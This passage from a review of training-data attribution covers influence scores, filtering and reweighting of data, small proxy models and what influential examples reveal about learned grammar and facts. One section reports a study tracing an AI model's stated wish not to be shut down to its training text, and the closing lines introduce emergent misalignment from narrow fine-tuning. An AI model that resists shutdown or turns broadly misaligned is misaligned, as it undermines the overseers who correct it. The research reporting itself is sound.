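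An earlier attempt to select text by influence had gone worse. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) studied transfer learning, where training on one task should help with another. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. They scored each pair by how it influenced the loss on MNLI, a similar collection with other kinds of text. About 40% of the pairs scored as beneficial and 60% as detrimental. Training on only the beneficial pairs or only the detrimental ones gave much lower accuracy on MNLI than training on a random subset. Pairs from the middle of the ranking did about as well as random ones or slightly better, and no subset beat the full data.

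Instability alone can't explain this, because a meaningless ranking would have produced subsets no worse than random ones. Large scores of either sign may mark unusual pairs, so both ends of the ranking would contain few ordinary ones. The scores also estimate the effect of deleting one pair, while Kocijan and Bowman deleted between a quarter and three quarters of the data at once. They read the selected pairs and found no obvious pattern.

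### What rare examples are worth

Feldman and Zhang's definition shows why rare but correct examples can score nearly as high as errors. Suppose a data set contains one photograph of an unusual breed of dog. If 95% of networks trained with the photograph label it correctly, and 10% of those trained without it do, its memorisation value is the difference, 0.85. Suppose the data set also contains an ordinary photograph of a dog labelled "cat". If 95% of networks trained with it reproduce that label, and 2% of those trained without it do, its value is 0.93. The two values are close, even though only the rare photograph helps networks label other images correctly, namely those of the same breed.

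According to Feldman and Zhang's long tail theory, learners memorise because many real data sets contain so many rare groups of examples that memorising their members gives the best results, even though the learner also memorises errors.

They then removed the ImageNet images with memorisation values of at least 0.3, about 32% of the total. Test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when a random 32% was removed. The harm from errors among the high-memorisation images was evidently smaller than the benefit of the rest.

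A smaller deletion on CIFAR-100 did more damage relative to its size. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly affected accuracy on a particular test image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the data, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5% over 100 runs. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%. Some of this is an artefact of CIFAR-100, where the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but over 80% of the pairs had weaker links.

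Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, fine-tuned a small BERT model on film reviews, sentence pairs and questions sorted by topic, and ranked the training examples with an influence function. On all three tasks, removing the top-ranked examples lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. Many of the top-ranked film reviews had correct labels but misleading words. For example, one praises a film for having neither a clear hero nor an outright villain. Among negative reviews in the top tenth, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% among all negative reviews.

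Whether to delete high-scoring examples therefore depends on what share of them are errors, which the scores don't show. Bejan and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Paracrawl is noise, so deleting them there removes few good sentence pairs.

### Shuffled labels and real mistakes

Bejan and colleagues tested the ranking on Natural Questions with artificial errors and with real ones. For the artificial errors, they shuffled the answers among a random 10% of the questions so that each question's answer changed. With scores from the last layers, 94% of the shuffled questions were in the top 30% of the ranking.

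That figure makes the method look better than it is, because only 29% of the shuffled questions were in the top 20% of the ranking, compared with 20% by chance. Deleting the top fifth would have missed most of the shuffled questions, and about 85% of the examples deleted would have had their original answers. Most of the shuffled questions were in the next tenth of the ranking, where they made up about two thirds of the examples. Bejan and colleagues suspect that other outliers already in the data ranked highest.

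The test on real errors used 205 randomly chosen questions that experts had checked. None of the questions with wrong labels was in the top 20% of the ranking, and most were in the middle or at the bottom. But the sample is small. If 15 of the 205 had wrong labels and the scores were unrelated to errors, there would be a 3.5% chance of finding none in the top fifth. With ten wrong labels, the chance would be 11%. The result is good evidence that the top of the ranking is not full of real errors, but weaker evidence that real errors are less common there than elsewhere.

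Real mistakes may have low self-influence scores because people tend to repeat them, so a model can partly predict one from the rest. *Natural Questions*, the paper that introduced the data, reports that each training question has a single annotation, so there is no second annotation to correct one person's reading of an ambiguous question.

*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared real and simulated errors in labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news text. A typical human error was to label "Swiss" as a place, while a simulated error labelled "Grand Prix" as one. Models fitted the real errors immediately and the simulated ones only later. The real errors also did more damage in most cases. The original expert annotations, with 5.5% errors, lowered the test score from 94.0 to 89.8, while 5.9% of simulated errors lowered it only to 93.7. The paper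 didn't compute influence scores, but its results suggest that the errors that self-influence is likely to miss can be the more harmful ones.

Image data complicates this account. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) estimated Feldman and Zhang's memorisation values for human errors in CIFAR-10N and for simulated errors with the same rates of confusion between classes. As expected, networks that had not trained on the errors predicted more of the human ones than the simulated ones. Some of the human errors formed clusters of similar images, such as deer labelled as horses. Yet overall, low memorisation values were more common among the simulated errors, because the networks often failed to learn those labels.

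The two results are compatible because self-influence and memorisation value can differ for a label that the model never learns. The label's memorisation value is near zero, since training on the example barely changes the prediction. But the model's error on it remains large, so its gradient and self-influence score can still be high. A shuffled answer can therefore rank near the top for self-influence whether or not the model has memorised it, while a wrong answer that the model would have predicted anyway ranks low on both measures.

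### Reweighting by score

Because the highest scores mix errors with useful examples, Bejan and colleagues propose changing how often the model trains on them instead of deleting them. They sort the data by self-influence and split it into equal buckets. At each training step, an algorithm picks a bucket, trains the model on a random batch from it, and receives a reward. One version of the reward is the fraction by which the step reduced the loss:

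reward = 1 − (loss after the step) / (loss before the step).

The other version measures how closely the batch's gradient matches the gradient on held-out data. The algorithm picks buckets with high rewards more often, but keeps trying all of them, so it can return to a bucket that becomes useful later.

| Data and measure | Full data | Filtering | Reweighting, 10 buckets | Reweighting, 25 buckets |
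|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracrawl, BLEU | 21.4 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 59.1 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Toxicity, F1 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 70.6 | 67.6 |

F1 combines the share of toxic comments the model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. On toxicity, nearly all of the gain disappeared with 25 buckets, and on Natural Questions the gain was as small as the loss from filtering. Reweighting's clearest advantages over filtering are that it needs no cut-off and that it did no worse than full data on any data set in the comparison. On TriviaQA, where filtering hurt performance, reweighting matched the full data.

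The algorithm also used the buckets differently across data sets. On Paracrawl it soon stopped using the 92% of pairs with the highest scores, which is close to the best cut-off for filtering. On toxicity it used the highest-scored bucket heavily throughout training. Buckets based on text length, rare words, question type or the overlap between question and passage brought little or no improvement on Natural Questions, so the self-influence ranking seems to matter, not just the flexible schedule. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to pretraining, using self-influence to weight each example as the model trains.

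Reweighting could also make transfer less of a problem, because the rewards come from the model being trained, not the one that supplied the scores. If a bucket harmed only the model that supplied the scores, the algorithm could learn to use it again. But it can't separate harmful from useful examples within a bucket. Because the rankings changed so much between architectures, Bejan and colleagues chose to compute and use their scores within a single architecture.

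## Using a small model to score data for a large one

Scoring training data with a large model often takes too much computation. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) estimates that scoring 80 million texts with a language model of 760 million parameters takes about 38 times as much computation as training the model. The computation grows with the size of the model, so developers often score the data with a smaller model, called a proxy. They then use these scores to choose data for the large model, which works only if the scores transfer to it.

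### Ten training sets and six test sets

Khaddaj and colleagues first tested whether changing the training data affects small and large language models similarly. They trained models on ten data sets. Six came from particular sources, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles. Algorithms assembled the other four, three by picking text expected to improve performance on a task and one by picking text expected to worsen it.

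The models had between about 40 million and 760 million parameters. Smaller models also trained on less text, so the smallest used about 370 times less computation than the largest. For each test set, Khaddaj and colleagues plotted the large model's loss against the small model's loss, with one point per training set. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the large model's loss that a straight line through the points accounts for:

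| Test set | R², proxy with 57 million parameters | R², proxy with 37 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 | – |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

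The larger of these proxies used 175 times less computation than the large model according to the main text, but 85 times less according to an appendix, which describes it as having 80 million parameters. The smallest proxy was also unreliable on TriviaQA. A proxy with low accuracy could still be useful. On HellaSwag, small models that did no better than guessing had losses that closely tracked the large model's.

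Each R² is calculated from only ten points, and each point is a whole training set. Wikipedia and a collection of code documentation differ so much that models of almost any size should agree on which better prepares a model for web text. That doesn't show that two models would agree about two Wikipedia articles. Khaddaj and colleagues did look at single test examples, but not single training examples. The small and large models' losses moved together on most HellaSwag questions and on far fewer SQuAD questions.

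Their experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs is closer to data cleaning. For each of four test images, they removed up to 10% of the training images. Some deletions removed the images with the highest or lowest influence on the test image, and others removed up to 75% of the images in its class. The R² between the results for a narrow network and one eight times wider was 0.97 to 0.99. However, removing most of a class probably changes a prediction far more than the other deletions do, which could account for much of that fit.

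### TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

To score single training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues used a method from *TRAK* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, near their trained values. A classifier then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it from millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients.
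3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression.
4. Average over several trained models.

For one model, the score of training example zᵢ for test example z' is

τᵢ = φ(z')ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) (1 − pᵢ),

where φ is a compressed gradient of the output, Φ is the table of these gradients for all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label of zᵢ. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian, and 1 − pᵢ is the residual.

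Khaddaj and colleagues dropped the residual because many of their networks fitted the training data so well that the residual was zero. In Koh and Liang's experiment, however, dropping it had made unimportant images look influential.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's errors mathematically. The linear approximation adds a lot of error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too far can lose that distinction. The formal results are for models with fewer parameters than training examples, but most of the networks in these experiments have more.

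Researchers usually judge TRAK by its linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets D₁, …, Dₘ of the training data, train a model on each, and record each model's output f on a test example. They then predict these outputs by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset. The LDS is the rank correlation ρ between the actual and predicted outputs,

LDS = ρ( f(z'; Dⱼ), Σ τᵢ over the examples i in Dⱼ ),

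averaged over test examples. To evaluate a proxy, they take the scores from the proxy and the outputs from the large model.

Influence scores can have a high LDS even if some have the wrong sign. Suppose one learner predicts the mean of its training numbers and another predicts the median. The training numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the test point is 2. We compute the influence scores for the mean learner and use them to predict how well the median learner does when trained on each of the four subsets of three numbers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual performance is 0.89, although 3 is scored as helpful but harms the median learner.

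### Similar accuracy from different rankings

On ImageNet, scores from the largest network had an LDS of 0.21 for that network. Scores from every smaller version, down to a thousandth of the size, had an LDS of at least 0.19 for the same network. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the target. All these values are low, which Khaddaj and colleagues attribute to the limits of current methods and the randomness of training. They warn that proxy size could matter more with a better method.

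An appendix compares the rankings directly. For CIFAR-10, the rank correlations with the scores of the widest network, which has 714 million parameters, were:

| Width relative to a standard ResNet-18 | Parameters | Rank correlation with the widest network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 45,000 | 0.14 |
| 1/4 | 700,000 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 11 million | 0.57 |
| 4 | 179 million | 0.70 |

The network with 700,000 parameters is about 1,000 times smaller than the widest, so it is close to the smallest size at which the LDS had not dropped much. Yet its ranking of the training images had a correlation of only 0.33 with the large network's. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each score was an average over only eight networks. Khaddaj and colleagues don't compare separate groups of networks of the same width, so the amount of noise is unknown.

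The language models' influence scores agreed even less. The rank correlation between the 125-million-parameter and 760-million-parameter models was 0.16 for influence on LAMBADA and 0.05 for influence on SQuAD. Noise probably matters more here, since each size had only three models, trained on different random subsets.

Nevertheless, the small models were good at choosing data. For each task, Khaddaj and colleagues used the scores to select about 9% of the 80 million texts, then trained a model with 760 million parameters on the selection. On both tasks, the resulting model did much better than one trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text, whichever small model supplied the scores. They report that performance did not drop until the small model's training computation was reduced to about a quarter of the large model's.

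A score that only weakly predicts usefulness can be enough to select millions of texts. Suppose that scores and true usefulness both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.1. Then about 57% of the texts in the top 9% are more useful than average. Over seven million texts that gain is reliable, but the score is a poor guide to whether any one text is useful. The models' scores may also have favoured the same kind of text. In one set of samples, a text that each model size rated among the most helpful for SQuAD was in question-and-answer form, but a text that the largest model rated among the most harmful was in that form too.

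The selection experiment tests only the top-ranked texts, so it doesn't show that the bottom-ranked ones would harm the large model. However, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) report that rankings of individual fine-tuning examples partly transfer between language models.

### Proxies for a model that is closed to outsiders

People outside a company may need a proxy because the company hasn't released its model. For example, a musician may want to know how much their recordings contributed to a music generator. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well proxies work in this situation, assuming the outsider has the training data.

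One of their targets was ResNet-9, a small image network that they trained to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs. They computed TRAK scores with various proxies and compared the predictions with 50 retrainings of the target:

| Proxy | Parameters relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 1 | 0.324 |
| Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
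| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |

TinyResNet, a cut-down ResNet-9, kept about two thirds of the LDS with 1.5% of the parameters. ResNet-18 did much worse than the deeper ResNet-9, though the two are almost equal in size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should match the target's architecture family, and that its size matters less.

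But it is hard to know in advance which architectures are similar enough. ResNet-18 was a worse proxy for ResNet-9 than a plain convolutional network was, even though both ResNets are residual networks. In the music experiment, where the target had six layers, a three-layer version did nearly as well as the target's own architecture (0.448 against 0.458), but a nine-layer version scored only 0.287. The larger proxies may have learned less well from small data sets, or TRAK may have compressed their gradients too far, since it reduced every gradient to 512 numbers in both experiments. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

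Training proxies to imitate the target model's outputs, which an outsider could do by querying a closed model, brought their outputs closer to the target's but hardly improved their attribution scores. Two models can make similar predictions and still have very different gradients.

The proxy doesn't have to be trained on the data it scores. The language model GPT-2 gave slightly better scores before fine-tuning than after it, with an LDS of 0.182 against 0.161. TRAK found flipped labels better than chance even with randomly initialised networks. Even before training, a network's gradients depend partly on which inputs look alike and which labels conflict. This could be one reason some flags transfer to other models, especially flags on mislabelled examples.

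Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS averages over retrained models, so it can't show whether a proxy explains one particular trained model. This matters less for data cleaning, which aims to improve a model trained later.

### Learning rates that reverse a ranking

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that small models can be unreliable at ranking even whole data sets. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM, a filtered web data set, and on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. DCLM gave better results at one typical learning rate (the size of the training steps), but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate that was also typical.

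Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the validation loss changes by about

−ηa + ½η²c,

where a is the dot product of the validation and training gradients, as in Grad-Dot, and c depends on the curvature of the validation loss along the training gradient. Suppose data set A has a = 1 and c = 8, while data set B has a = 0.8 and c = 2. At η = 0.01, A lowers the loss more (by 0.0096 against 0.0079). At η = 0.1, B does (by 0.07 against 0.06).

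Developers usually tune a large model's learning rate to the chosen data, so a small model with a fixed learning rate can favour data that merely suits that rate. Wang and colleagues propose training the small model with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 data sets that differed in sources, filtering or removal of repeated text, and tuned the large models' settings separately for each. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With the lower rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model.

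These results are consistent with those of Khaddaj and colleagues, whose ten data sets differed more from one another. A proxy that reliably distinguishes books from code documentation may fail to distinguish two versions of the same web data. Deleting a few flagged examples changes the data even less.

Wang and colleagues prove that low learning rates preserve the order of data sets for a simple type of network in which only the last layer learns. The proof assumes no label noise, so it does not cover randomly mislabelled examples. Their experiments ranked data sets rather than single examples, using models of up to 1 billion parameters that saw each text once.

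### Text that harms small models and helps large ones

Even a perfect measurement on a small model could be wrong for a large one, because the effect of the data can change with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of raw web text containing 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) and applied five standard filters. The loosest kept 50% of the text and the strictest 2%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text for as long as this helped, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections.

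A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change this. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better when trained on the raw text than on any filtered version.

Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added bad text. In one test, they added web pages with the words in random order, up to eight times as much as the original text. This hurt the smallest model. After enough training, the model with 330 million parameters did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except in the most extreme mixture, where it was still improving when training stopped. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together. Strings of random letters carry no such information, but larger models mostly learned to tolerate them too.

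The same web page can therefore harm a small model and help a large one, or harm a large model early in training and help it later. Calling a page harmful is incomplete without specifying the model and the amount of training. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) describes a similar pattern in worked solutions to reasoning problems. Small models learn most from solutions to which they already assign high probability, while large models can gain more from unlikely solutions, though this may take longer training. Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit from harder preference pairs also fits this pattern.

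The choice of comparison data also matters. Mohri and colleagues compared the raw text with much smaller filtered versions, so a filtered version could do worse just because it had too little text, even if the text removed was worse than average. They partly addressed this by giving the strictest filter about seven times as much text, but the filtered text still did worse than the raw sample. A retraining test, however, would compare each filtered version with a random sample of the same size, and the filtered text might well do better.

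The result also depends on a great deal of computation. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text gave better results than filtered text after about one pass through the sample of 670 million tokens, but only after ten passes through a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to a web collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that raw text would overtake text selected by one common filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing training runs. They expect filtering to remain important when computation is limited. They studied pretraining without any later fine-tuning.

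They don't extend the conclusion to wrong labels. A model can learn to treat shuffled text as a separate kind of document, but a false statement in an ordinary article looks like the true ones. They expect a model of any size to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often. Under their simple model of learning, filtering helps when it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In a small check of web pages on subjects such as astronomy and genetics, pages that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence against deleting text because it looks poor than against deleting examples with wrong labels.

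Matlin and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that an influence ranking is useful only for the training run that produced it. They suggest using rankings to find general properties of harmful text, then testing those properties on new data. Their main example is IF-Guide, in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. They then scored individual tokens and penalised the model on about 2% of them during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Penalising tokens chosen with the small model also reduced toxicity in models of up to 1 billion parameters. The larger models trained on the same text, so the experiment shows that the chosen tokens transfer between model sizes, but not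 that a property found this way would identify harmful text in other data.

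## Whether influential examples explain what a language model learned

To explain a model's behaviour, people often read the training examples with the highest influence on it and look for what they have in common. If a language model prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", one would expect the top examples to contain reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this expectation in *Under the Influence* (2026) by setting up cases where they knew which sentences had taught the model.

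### Training with and without reflexive pronouns

They split a large collection of English text into sentences that contain a reflexive pronoun and sentences that don't. They trained one model on all the sentences and a second only on those without reflexives. They then compared the two models on 1,000 pairs of sentences to check that the sentences with reflexives had taught the first model to choose the right pronoun. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. They then computed influence scores for the first model and counted how many of the ten highest-scored sentences for each pair contained a reflexive.

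They repeated this for three other grammatical patterns, using small models of the GPT-2 type. The table shows accuracy with and without the removed sentences, for three amounts of training text:

| Correct and incorrect example | 68 million tokens | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself / herself | 58.1% → 61.7% | 74.7% → 30.5% | 75.0% → 49.9% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 34% → 18% | 73% → 46% | 86% → 54% |
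| There are few cars / There are all cars | 91.7% → 68.5% | 98.1% → 93.4% | 98.1% → 91.3% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 21.8% → 12.6% | 39.3% → 27.8% | 58.7% → 44.5% |

With 5.6 billion tokens, the removed sentences clearly mattered for reflexives. They mattered much less for sentences like "there are few cars", possibly because the filter missed about a fifth of those.

The main analysis used only the pairs that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, which numbered 354 for reflexives. Some of these differences probably arose by chance, because the two models started from the same weights but saw their data in different orders, and the reduced model got another 103 pairs right that the full model got wrong.

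### The contrastive score

A sentence can have high influence on "The boy hurt himself" because it is about boys or injuries. To remove such effects, Sindlinger and colleagues subtract a training sentence's influence on the incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct one:

contrast(z) = I(z, correct) − I(z, incorrect).

Suppose the training sentence "The boy hurt his knee" scores 0.30 on the correct sentence and 0.28 on the incorrect one, while "The king crowned himself" scores 0.20 and 0.05. The first training sentence ranks higher if we use only the correct sentence, but its contrast, the difference between its two scores, is 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the second.

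Comparing a right answer with a wrong one requires someone to know the right answer and write a wrong one that differs only in the property being studied, which is rarely possible for a chatbot's long reply. Ranking examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for "there" sentences and "which" questions, but much less well for reflexives and words like "anymore".

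"The king crowned himself" might still have a high contrast either because it teaches a model that pronouns agree with their subjects or because it just makes "himself" more likely after any subject. Scoring the pair "The girl hurt herself" and "The girl hurt himself" as well would help tell these apart. A sentence that taught agreement should improve the model on both pairs, while one that only made "himself" more likely should improve it on the pair about the boy and worsen it on the one about the girl.

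The pronoun itself seems to matter a lot. At 5.6 billion tokens, 96% of the reflexive sentences that the scores recovered contained the same pronoun as the test sentence. At 68 million tokens, the scores recovered a larger share of reflexive sentences than at 5.6 billion, even though there was no sign that those sentences had taught the rule, since the model trained without them was slightly more accurate than the full model.

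### Gradient methods and keyword search

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three influence methods, all of which compress the gradients and divide them by their lengths. Gradient similarity ignores the Hessian. TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), estimates the Hessian from the gradients of both training and test sentences, and gives less weight to directions prominent across the test sentences. K-FAC omits EK-FAC's final correction, which made little difference here.

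The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model at all. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the target property, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
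| Words like "anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below K-FAC |
| "There" with a quantifier | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below K-FAC |
| "Which" questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | Similar to K-FAC |

K-FAC was the best influence method for every pattern. The amount of training text changed the results only modestly, except for reflexives.

The test sentences for reflexives differ only in the pronoun, so the BM25 contrast depends only on which pronoun a training sentence contains. The researchers also identified the target sentences by their pronouns, which explains BM25's perfect score. BM25 would give the same ranking for a model that had learned nothing. The test therefore measures how well a method finds sentences with the property, and a method could do well without finding the sentences that influenced the model most.

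### Influential sentences without the pattern

Many of the other highly ranked sentences had part of the pattern. For reflexives, "the boy hurt his knee" has a pronoun that matches its subject but isn't reflexive. For words like "anymore", some sentences had a negation without such a word, or the word without a negation. Sindlinger and colleagues consider most of these sentences indirectly relevant. But negation is common, so some randomly chosen sentences would also match part of the pattern.

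Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, made that comparison and also tested whether such sentences matter. They trained five language models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and used EK-FAC to score the training sentences' influence on 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it, deleted the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained. As a control, they deleted random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

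Deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than the control did for every pattern and all five models, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Deleting sentences chosen by BM25 usually had little effect. The influential sentences also met part of the pattern's grammatical definition typically 4.7 times as often as the random ones. Sentences without the full pattern can therefore influence the model, and some of the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues counted as misses may have been correct.

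How narrowly researchers define the pattern also affects which examples count as misses. Both papers tested reflexives on the same set of sentence pairs, such as "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". Sindlinger and colleagues counted any sentence with a reflexive as direct evidence. Dai and colleagues required the subject to contain a relative clause, like "that thought about Alice", so they classed "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect. Some of the influential sentences they classed as indirect would therefore be direct evidence under Sindlinger and colleagues' definition.

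For reflexives, deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy from 59.1% to 33.6%, while the random deletion left it at 62.1%. A model that had only lost the rule should score at chance, about 50%. The much lower score suggests that the deletion biased the models toward wrong answers, perhaps because of some regularity in how the test sentences were built. The deleted sentences clearly affected the answers, but they may not have taught the models grammar.

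### Facts and the documents that state them

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in all three phrasings of the question. Among facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences, a model trained on Wikipedia had learned 20.5%. Removing the sentences about the learned facts lowered this only to 17.3%, partly because the model learned some new facts. For example, without the sentences about Warsaw, Warsaw no longer competed with Prague as the answer to a question about the Czech Republic.

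The influence methods recovered few sentences that mention both names. Such sentences made up at most 26% of the top ten on Wikipedia and 35% on the other collection. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the names, and 22% were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." These two groups overlap. Dividing each gradient by its length gives a single name more weight in a very short text, so these fragments may rank highly because they are short.

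A sentence with only one name may still help by making "Poland" a more likely answer in general. The experiment can't show how much, because for less common names the researchers removed sentences that mention only one name as well as those that mention both. The drop in accuracy could come from losing either kind of sentence.

Chang and colleagues had found a similar gap at a much larger scale. They used TrackStar to search all 365 million passages they had used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25's top ten results included a passage stating the fact for 84.5% of the 5,415 facts tested, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.8.

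This measure favours TrackStar, because the effect of a small training step depends on the same gradients that TrackStar compares. It also measures how much the finished model would learn from seeing a passage again, which may be little even if the model learned a fact from that passage early in training.

Some of the other passages TrackStar retrieved supported a reasonable guess. When the query was about the native language of a man with a Dutch name, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Others were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast retrieved for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded. As models got larger and trained for longer, TrackStar found more passages that stated the fact in the query.

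Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematics. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The 500 highest-scoring documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They attribute the lower figure to more obscure questions, such as the year a particular library opened. They searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so documents outside that sample could have stated the missing answers.

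For the mathematics questions, the answers almost never appeared in the top 500 documents, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Many top documents instead showed a method. A formula or code for finding the slope between two points appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents also tended to have similar influence on different questions of the same type, but this mostly did not extend to control questions that looked similar and needed no reasoning. The controls test whether similar wording could explain the result, so this is better evidence for a shared method than the content of the top documents alone.

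### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues found that the content of influential text changes with model size. One case they studied was an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but were about subjects like a struggling government coalition. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another top passage described a man close to death in the desert.

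Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same research, reports a result that supports the thematic reading. The researchers translated the shutdown conversation into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the English passages on the translations. That influence was considerably stronger in larger models, a result that is hard to explain by shared English words.

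Grosse and colleagues usually left out passages whose influence came from only a few words, because many of these looked irrelevant, so the published examples probably look more meaningful than the unfiltered rankings. The researchers did not know whether the omitted passages were errors or real influences. They also found that even a passage on the right subject had almost no influence if the words related to the answer came before those related to the question.

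### Reading flagged examples

The same ambiguity arises when people flag harmful training data. Suppose most of the training examples with the highest influence on a chatbot's rude replies are short forum posts. Their tone, length, topic or layout could each explain the scores. Deleting these posts might still help, as Dai and colleagues' deletions changed their models' answers. But a rule based on reading them, such as "remove forum posts", could delete harmless text and miss rude text from other sources.

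*Concept Influence* (2026) argues that scores for specific examples depend too much on the syntax of the prompt. It proposes measuring influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as rudeness. This could make the ranking more relevant, but the flagged examples would still have other features in common. A more direct way to test whether a feature is the cause is to remove every example that has it, whatever its score, and retrain, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with reflexives.

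Their experiment doesn't show whether influence scores from another training run would flag the same sentences. They used one seed for each amount of text, gave the full and reduced models the same starting weights, and computed influence scores only for the full model. Dai and colleagues used five sets of starting weights, but they retrained each model with the same starting weights and data order as the model used to compute its scores. Testing whether the results transfer between runs would require deleting the sentences flagged using one of the five models and retraining from the starting weights of another.

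## Harmful advice that misaligns some models more than others

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad example can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to coding.

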